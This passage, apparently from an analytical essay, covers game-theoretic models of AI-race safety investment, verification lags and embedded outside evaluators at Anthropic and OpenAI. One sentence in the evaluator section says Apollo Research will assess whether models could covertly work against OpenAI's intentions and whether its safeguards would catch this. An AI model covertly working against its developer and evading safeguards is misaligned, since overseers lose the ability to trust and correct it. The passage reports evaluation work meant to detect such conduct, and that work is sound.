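Now suppose B sees only an auditor's report, which is right 99% of the time. If A is certain to be careful in equilibrium, B knows this before the report arrives. B must then treat a report of haste as a mistake and stay careful. A can therefore get 5 by being hasty, so it is not an equilibrium for both to be careful. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to be hasty, just as if there were no auditor. A more accurate auditor would not help unless it never made mistakes.

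Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose A is careful with probability 0.99. Because the auditor is wrong 1% of the time, a report of haste is as likely to be true as false, and B is indifferent between its two choices when it receives one. If B stays careful after every report of care and after 66% of reports of haste, A expects 3.99 from either choice, almost as much as with a perfect auditor. They showed that an equilibrium close to the commitment outcome exists when errors are rare, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it.

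On either view, B pays attention to a report only if it has some doubt about what A did. Too much doubt can also be harmful, because nobody may then believe an honest firm. Suppose A chooses first in the three-level example, and B's report is right 99% of the time and wrong in either direction 0.5% of the time. In one equilibrium, A chooses None or Some with equal probability. B knows this, so it treats a report of Full as an error and never chooses Full in reply. A gets about 1.015 at either lower level and would get 0 from Full. With perfect reports, both firms would get 5.

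### A rival that may already have stopped

Firms can also learn about a rival's conduct while the race is still going on. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each learn, after a delay, whether the other has stopped developing. Neither firm spends anything on safety in their model. Stopping resembles a very large safety investment because it can reduce the danger to both firms but puts the firm that stops at a disadvantage, so the results apply to hidden safety budgets only by analogy.

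Each firm's technology advances at a constant rate until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

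If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the more advanced technology reaches at least the point where a monopolist would stop. It goes no further than the point where a firm tied with its rival would stop if it expected the rival's technology to stay where it is. At this upper limit, a small further step would raise the firm's future profits by the same proportion as it lowers its chance of surviving to earn them.

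A firm at the ceiling can safely stop, because its rival will see that it has stopped and then have no reason to continue alone. The floor depends on the assumption that progress raises a firm's profits by at least as large a proportion when its rival is more advanced. Under that assumption, the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

In one example, which the paper calls a score contest, a firm with technology *x* and a rival at *y* earns a profit in proportion to

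exp(β*x*) × exp(γ*x*) / [exp(γ*x*) + exp(γ*y*)],

where exp is the exponential function. The number β measures how fast the prize grows with the firm's own technology, and γ measures how strongly technology affects the firm's share of it. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at rate κ. For two firms that are level, a small step raises profit at the proportional rate β + γ/2. Setting this equal to the hazard gives the ceiling:

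(1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

If β is 0.3, γ is 1, λ₀ is 0.2 and κ is 0.4, the ceiling is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47, and the floor is about 1.91. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these numbers, both firms stop at the ceiling. By then the accumulated hazard is 1.5, so the probability that a disaster has already happened is 78%, even though the firms can see everything. If γ were 0, the firms would split the prize evenly whatever they did. They would stop at 1.01, and the probability of disaster would be 22%.

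### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose a firm stops, and the news takes a random time to reach its rival, with an average of 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Until the news arrives, the rival cannot tell whether the firm has stopped, so it carries on. Meanwhile, the firm falls behind and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for profits equal to exp(α × own technology − β × rival's technology) and a constant hazard λ greater than α. Both firms would then stop immediately if each could see the other do so. Racing forever is nevertheless an equilibrium if the detection rate is below

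*r*α/(λ − α + β),

where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. Their illustration uses α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1, which makes the threshold 1/15. (These numbers break the paper's own requirement that *r* exceed α − β, but all the values used here stay finite without it.) If the unit of time is a year, news of a stop would have to take more than 15 years on average to make endless racing an equilibrium.

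The lag is so long because stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.18 times. Even a small chance that the rival will notice and follow makes it worthwhile to stop first. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the critical lag falls to 2.3 years. If news takes longer than the critical lag to arrive, the firms may race forever, but there are also equilibria in which both stop.

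When detection is faster than the threshold, each firm would still prefer to stop second, so the two enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop. In the illustration, when detection is fast, outlasting the rival raises a firm's payoff by about 7.5/ω, while each year of joint delay lowers it by about 7.5, so neither firm will hold out for much longer than the average detection lag.

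More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most a constant multiple of the average lag, but the constant is large. With the illustration's numbers, the theorem applies only if the average lag is below about 19 days, and for a one-week lag it guarantees only that the expected overshoot is below about five months' progress. The theorem also requires the hazard to be bounded, so it does not cover the score contest above, where the hazard grows without limit.

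### When a rival may never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a rational firm that thought the danger negligible might behave the same way. In the same illustration, stopping is worth 0.74 against such a rival and racing is worth 1.18, so a firm loses 0.44 by stopping.

With an average lag of two years, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

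- Below 8.7%, every equilibrium has both firms racing forever.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17.4%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival likely enough to continue, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited in every equilibrium. If each puts the probability of a rational rival at 50%, that chance is at most 4.4%.

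These are thresholds of *p*-belief, like the 50% confidence that makes Full the only best reply in the three-level example, but here they also depend on how fast news travels. Faster news can first prevent cooperation and then restore it. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is 8.3% likely to be rational, or odds of 0.09 to 1. A benefit that depends on a rational rival must then exceed 4.8 to make up for the possible loss of 0.44.

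| Average lag | Benefit of stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Benefit of stopping first instead of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 5.0 | 1.7 | Firms can stop together |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | A firm is willing to stop first |

If news that a rival has stopped takes 2.5 years to arrive, a firm loses too much by waiting for it, so a rational firm will stop at an agreed time. With a lag of one year, both firms would rather wait, so neither stops. With a lag of six months, a firm loses even less by waiting, but if it stops first, it can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

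A regulator who halved the reporting delay could therefore make matters worse if firms distrusted each other and the new delay was still long. Faster detection has no such drawback in the model when each firm knows the other is rational. The percentages mean little outside the example, where they are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

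A month later, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) dropped the assumption that a firm can never restart. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* whatever the firms do. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is above this threshold. In the main model, firms see each other's progress and can react to it.

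Firms are pacing if they stay level with the safety threshold, and racing if they always go at full speed. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. With α and β defined as before, there are three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
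- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the technology and safety. Cooperation is easier when the technology is more dangerous, because both firms have more to lose. In the middle range, though, a firm cannot bring about pacing on its own. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races too.

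Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm develops its model internally and deploys its progress after a fixed lag *L*. Until then, the progress is invisible to its rival and doesn't affect profits or risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The threat that the rival will race in response can still deter it if the lag is short enough, and their formula gives the longest lag at which this works. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold.

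| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | Any |

The unit of time in this table has no calendar meaning, but the table still shows that transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. A shorter lag never makes pacing harder here, because no firm suspects that its rival is unable to stop. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

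### Who can check, and when rivals would find out

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track its internal research. Competitors could also tell each other what they are doing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that US antitrust law may deter closer cooperation, since regulators could object to companies sharing competitively sensitive information or making agreements that restrict output.

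In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

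An earlier METR assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how much rivals might learn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, whose training runs had ended between July and October. Outsiders thus learned of these models up to about four months after training ended. Also on 5 November, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), which covered models as of 15 July.

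A four-month lag would be shorter than any in the table for rivals who may never stop, but the table's numbers are not tied to real companies. In addition, METR measured development speed, which is closer to the hidden progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* than to a hidden safety budget.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped others go faster, which would increase the danger.

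This is a reasonable defence, but it exposes a conflict in using evaluators to reassure competitors. Competitors need to know what a firm is doing, but the firm has most reason to hide the details from them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have employees watch the evaluators and to stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Rivals must therefore rely on the published conclusions. Their trust in these may depend on who appointed the evaluators, and companies currently choose their own.

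The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of its terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

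Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and some conversations with staff require the company's involvement. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

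ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents these assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this voluntary agreement of September 2026, companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026, reprinted from CNBC) notes that it is still unclear who will pay these auditors, what they will be able to see and to whom they will report.

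California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. As enacted, it does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Lawsuits, including California's recent case against OpenAI, may eventually reveal more, but evidence in court usually concerns decisions that a firm made long before.

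| Check | What it could reveal | Who would learn it, and when | Belief it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | The public, after redactions; months late if earlier reports are a guide | A rival's conduct or capability probably lies in a certain range |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour and gaps in safeguards | OpenAI first, then the public; Apollo's team stays four months | A firm's technology is more or less dangerous than others thought |
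| Auditors under the accord | Not settled | Not settled | So far, only that each firm has made a promise |
| State reporting laws | Safety policies and serious incidents | The public for policies; officials within days for incidents | A firm follows its published policy, if rivals trust it |

Unlike a private tip, a public report can bring firms close to common belief in its conclusions, because each firm can read it and expect its rivals to have read it too. The report cannot reveal what a rival will do next, and it supports Nash equilibrium only if it also makes the firms' expectations of each other known.

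Timing limits what any of these checks can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangerous behaviour that arises during training or internal use. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly verify or refute them.

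One such claim could be that each firm in the three-level example spends at least Some on safety. If an evaluator whom both firms trusted certified this publicly, it could give them the confidence of more than 70% that leads both to choose Full. Competitors would learn far less from the certificate than from the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. The evaluator would have to renew the certificate as often as the firms could change their budgets, because a firm that met the minimum in July might have dropped below it by December.

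## What models of the AI race assume and find

Most models of the AI race do not consider whether firms can check each other's safety spending. When firms in these models lack information, it is usually about their rivals' capabilities, their rivals' test results or where the danger begins. Firms normally choose their safety levels at the same time, so they do not see each other's choices, but the models assume some form of Nash equilibrium, in which every firm predicts those choices correctly.

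### Capability minus safety

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

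A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 5, dropping all precautions helps a team a fifth as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

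Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about who knows the teams' capabilities. If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level in equilibrium. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *es*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

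*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if this is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are safer.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters, and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The second team could win only by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of slightly less than 0.2. If it loses, its payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try to win.

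The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When capability matters a lot, public knowledge is the most dangerous, because the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, and such a team rarely wins. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger from public knowledge an information hazard.

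Adding teams increases the risk if no team knows any team's capability or if every team knows all of them. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. For example, when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The dangerous information in the model is about capability. An inspector who published only safety budgets would not reveal it, so these results are not an argument against safety inspections. In practice, information about safety and capability is hard to separate. METR's reports on Anthropic, for example, covered both its safety practices and how fast its models were improving.

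Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others' reductions. This process would not work if safety investments were hidden.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and firms can lower it without checking anybody's safety budget. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by each firm to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge has the same effect on firms' choices as multiplying their enmity by

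(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*),

where *w* measures how much a firm minds the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. If τ is 0.5 and *w* is 0.2, the leader in the example above raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. The pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm risks being the only one to give its profits away. Firms must still believe that the winner will pay, and a company with such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

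### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider this too extreme and add luck. In their version, a team with score *k* beats a rival with score *k*′ with probability

exp(*mk*)/[exp(*mk*) + exp(*mk*′)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. For two equally capable teams with full enmity who know each other's capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is 2/*m* whenever *m* is above 2. This level is 1/3 when *m* is 6 and approaches 0 as *m* grows.

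Telling teams about each other's capabilities makes them compete less if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. Even then the difference can be slight. In the limit without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as either for every value of *m*.

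Whether public knowledge is harmful therefore depends on how AI progress happens. Emery and colleagues expect a decisive race if progress comes from running known methods on more computers, and a less decisive one if researchers don't know which methods will work.

They also let the loser's safety level affect the risk of disaster. If the loser's safety counts for half of the total, enmity is full and nobody knows any team's capability, teams choose half as much safety as when only the winner's safety matters, unless they were already choosing the maximum. A team's caution still lowers its chance of winning by the same amount, but now protects it less if it wins. This version is closer to a race with hidden safety budgets, because a rival's secret neglect of precautions can ruin the winner.

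### Firms that disagree about the cost of safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to modelling a safety budget. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A firm that spends *X* on performance and *Y* on safety gets

performance *p* = *BX*^β and safety *s* = *AY*^α *p*^(−θ).

If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. In the main version, each firm avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), and one firm's disaster harms them all.

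The firms may disagree about *A*, which measures how much safety a given amount of computing produces. But Jensen and colleagues assume that each firm knows exactly what the others believe. A firm that cannot see its rival's safety budget will rarely know its rival's private estimate of *A*.

The model has no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues compute pure Nash equilibria numerically. With identical firms, more expensive computing increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, θ must be above 1. When the condition holds, higher prices increase safety because firms cut performance enough to make their remaining safety work more effective.

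A large enough subsidy to one firm can bring the risk close to zero, because the firm's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy typically reduces the risk if it goes to a firm that thinks safety is much harder than its rival does, but often increases the risk if that firm thinks safety is only somewhat harder. A government would therefore need to know how far apart the firms' beliefs are before choosing which firm to support.

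### The most reckless firm and the number of competitors

In the models so far, each firm's own safety level determines how likely its technology is to cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes a single danger threshold that nobody knows. Each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and if any firm crosses the threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, a firm's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same expression for all the firms. The higher α is, the more a small lead in looseness improves a firm's chance of winning.

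A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any pure equilibrium, all firms are therefore equally strict, even if some care much more about winning than others. Having no firm impose restrictions is always an equilibrium. If α is not too high, there are also equilibria in which all firms impose some restrictions, and whether a given level of restriction is an equilibrium depends only on the firm that cares most about winning.

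Suppose the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. Polborn's formula gives the following risk in the most careful equilibrium:

| Number of firms | Risk if α is 3 | Risk if α is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A race between two firms is the worst case for safety, because with more firms a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for each firm.

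A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion from Polborn's earlier model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The contest example behaves the same way. The conclusions differ partly because, in Polborn's earlier model, loosening restrictions takes no resources and only the firm with the loosest restrictions affects the risk.

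The 2026 model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they race because "other firms are racing". A firm that stays out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

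Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses when the number of firms crosses the critical size. UChicago News reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers then have enough for both speed and caution. A regulator who restricted chips in such a market might increase the risk.

In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to being more careful, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. As in the contest example, this works only if rivals can check the commitment.

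### When to release

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when firms will release a product whose safety is uncertain. Each of two firms can release now, or spend a period testing and then decide whether to release. An early release publicly reveals whether the product is safe, while test results stay private. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

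Suppose tests are perfectly reliable and each product is safe with probability 80%. If a firm releases alone, a safe product earns 1 a period and an unsafe one costs 4.5 in liability, so the expected payoff from an immediate release is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. The firms' technologies are similar enough that both products are safe with probability 72%. If the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market instead of half, its lead is later worth an extra 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 on average.

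| First firm's later market share | Later gain from going first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.18 | Early release is best whatever the rival does |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | 0.036 | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |

The middle row has two equilibria because a firm expects to lose less from releasing early if its rival does too. The firms then share the market, so each expects to lose only 0.05 at first, less than the later gain of 0.072. A firm that releases early while its rival waits expects to lose 0.1 at first. Both firms would be better off waiting, but a firm will release early if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

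In this example, more similar technologies make early release more tempting because both products are more likely to be safe and compete later. But if tests are poor, similarity can discourage early release, since each firm can learn a good deal about its own product from the other's release and may wait for the other to take the risk. In some cases, exactly one firm releases early in equilibrium, and the model does not determine which one.

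Safety can also attract customers or avoid costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies an AI provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An unsafe chatbot damages a business's reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and the businesses then bargain over fees, add their own training and compete for customers.

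Tsoy solves an approximate version in which each business aims for a fixed total of effective safety training. If the target is 10 and the provider supplies 4, the business adds 6, whatever its rivals do. The business therefore needs to know how much the provider supplied, but not how much its rivals added. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it cannot collect the full benefit in fees.

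These results concern errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The approximation also assumes that access to the model does not let one business drive out its competitors. The models of races to AGI instead assume that failure is catastrophic and that being first brings a large advantage.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People who disagree about whether an AI race can be stopped often disagree about which simple game it resembles. Suppose two firms each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets 3 if both choose restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 plus a first-mover advantage of 2, minus the expected loss from the danger it creates, and the other gets 0.

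| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm races, danger costs 1** | 4 | 1 |
| **Firm races, danger costs 3** | 2 | 1 |

If the danger lowers payoffs by 1, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs rank from best to worst as racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing and restraint alone. If the danger lowers payoffs by 3, mutual restraint ranks above racing alone, and the game becomes an assurance game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

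A 2025 analysis by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, linked to the research organisation RAND, connects the two games. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), they start from a prisoner's dilemma and find that cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium once the loss from the risk exceeds the first-mover advantage. In the table, this happens when the loss is greater than 2.

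Tan argues that the size of a potential catastrophe does not deter players from deploying AGI. In his model, two players choose when to deploy, the winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally. A player that waits will still suffer if its rival's AGI causes a catastrophe, so the harm cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a loss, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because players expect a loss from more deployments but waiting is still no better.

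The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different columns of the table. If the rival races, the danger it creates reduces the firm's payoff by the same amount whether or not the firm races too. If the rival restrains itself, the firm creates a danger only by racing, so the danger lowers its payoff from racing but not from restraint. Tan explains the difference similarly, saying that the RAND analysis covers a choice made before the race begins, whereas he assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. Whether his conclusion applies therefore depends on whether a firm has any reason to expect restraint from its rival.

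*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as the more pessimistic label. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement over superintelligence would be very unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. One reader objected in a comment that winning could be at least as good as doom would be bad, since the winner could use vast resources for its own purposes. A firm whose managers thought this way might have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma even if they took the danger seriously, but the reader doubted that real decision-makers reason like this.

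Hidden investment matters little in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would prefer to race even if an inspector proved that its rival was restraining itself. Inspection helps only if it makes a penalty possible, for example by letting firms enforce a contract or retaliate later.

In the assurance game, the outcome can depend on whether investment is hidden. With the danger at 3, a firm should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Reliable evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to persuade it, without a penalty. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout could apply to either game. An agreement needs penalties if a firm would gain by breaking out even against a restrained rival, but inspection could be enough if firms would break out only for fear that others would do it first.

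A firm may also be unsure which game its rival thinks they are playing. If it believes its rival is more than 50% likely to consider the danger small, and therefore to race, it will race too, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

### Which results depend on equilibrium?

A preliminary search of the literature found no model of the AI race that uses rationalizability or best-reply closed sets, though one may exist. The main models use Nash equilibrium or its extensions, sometimes together with dominance. In evolutionary models, firms instead copy successful behaviour.

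The papers don't examine which of these results would still hold if firms knew only the structure of the race and had common belief in rationality. The answers in the table are new calculations based on the papers' formulas.

| Result | Concept behind it | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows any capability | Nash equilibrium | Yes, for two teams with full enmity |
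| Same model, each team knows its own | Bayesian Nash equilibrium | No |
| Same model, capabilities are public | Nash equilibrium | No |
| Emery and colleagues, capabilities are public and luck matters | Nash equilibrium | Yes, for two teams with full enmity |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nash equilibrium, computed numerically | Unknown |
| Polborn, very decisive contest | Nash equilibrium | Yes |
| Same model, most careful equilibrium | Choice of the best Nash equilibrium | No |
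| Choi and colleagues, large or small advantage with perfect tests | Dominance | Yes |
| Same model, moderate advantage | One of two Nash equilibria | No |
| Tsoy, businesses' own safety training | Nash equilibrium, solved stage by stage | Yes, in the approximation |
| Tan | Equilibrium of a preemption game | Only if firms have no reason to expect restraint |

Results based on dominance still hold when firms cannot verify each other's investments, because a firm does not need to predict its rival. Some other results hold because repeatedly deleting choices that are never a best response leaves only one. For example, if two teams have full enmity and know nothing about capability, and μ is 1, each team's best safety level is between 0.33 and 0.82 whatever it expects of its rival. If both teams know this, the range narrows to between 0.44 and 0.70. They can repeat this reasoning without seeing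 each other's safety budgets, which narrows the range to between 0.48 and 0.62 and eventually to the equilibrium level of 0.5.

If each team knows its own capability, deletion leaves a much wider range of safety levels. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 in equilibrium, but it can justify any level from 0.4 up to almost 0.8. For example, it may choose 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.1, because it expects nearly every kind of rival to score just under 0.1. Such a rival could justify its own choice in a similar way, by expecting the team to score slightly lower still, and this chain of expectations never has to end.

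If both teams reasoned this way, the risk of disaster could fall to about 33%, compared with 67% in equilibrium and 50% when nobody knows either team's capability. The finding that ignorance is safer than private knowledge therefore requires both that teams are rational and that each knows how its rival's safety level depends on the rival's capability.

The result for public capabilities depends on which equilibrium is chosen. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was 0.4. But if ties go to the leader, as the formula requires, there is also an equilibrium where the leader chooses 0.2 and the second team chooses 0, because the second team cannot win and the leader would lose if it were any safer. The leader's equilibrium level can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and the formula gives the safest. Under rationalizability, the leader can justify any level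 from 0.2 to 1, because a rival that is certain to lose has no reason to prefer one safety level to another.

A little luck removes this problem, as the minimum speed did in the contest example. Emery and colleagues prove that every positive value of *m* gives exactly one pure equilibrium, which approaches the level given by the formula as *m* grows. With full enmity, this equilibrium is also the only outcome that survives repeated deletion, because a team's proportional gain from extra safety rises with its rival's safety.

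In Polborn's model, the prediction that nobody imposes restrictions still holds if the contest is decisive enough. At any level of restriction short of complete recklessness, the firm that is keenest to win prefers to be slightly less careful than its rivals, and the others then have no reason to stay more careful. Repeated deletion therefore removes the most careful remaining choices until only complete recklessness is left.

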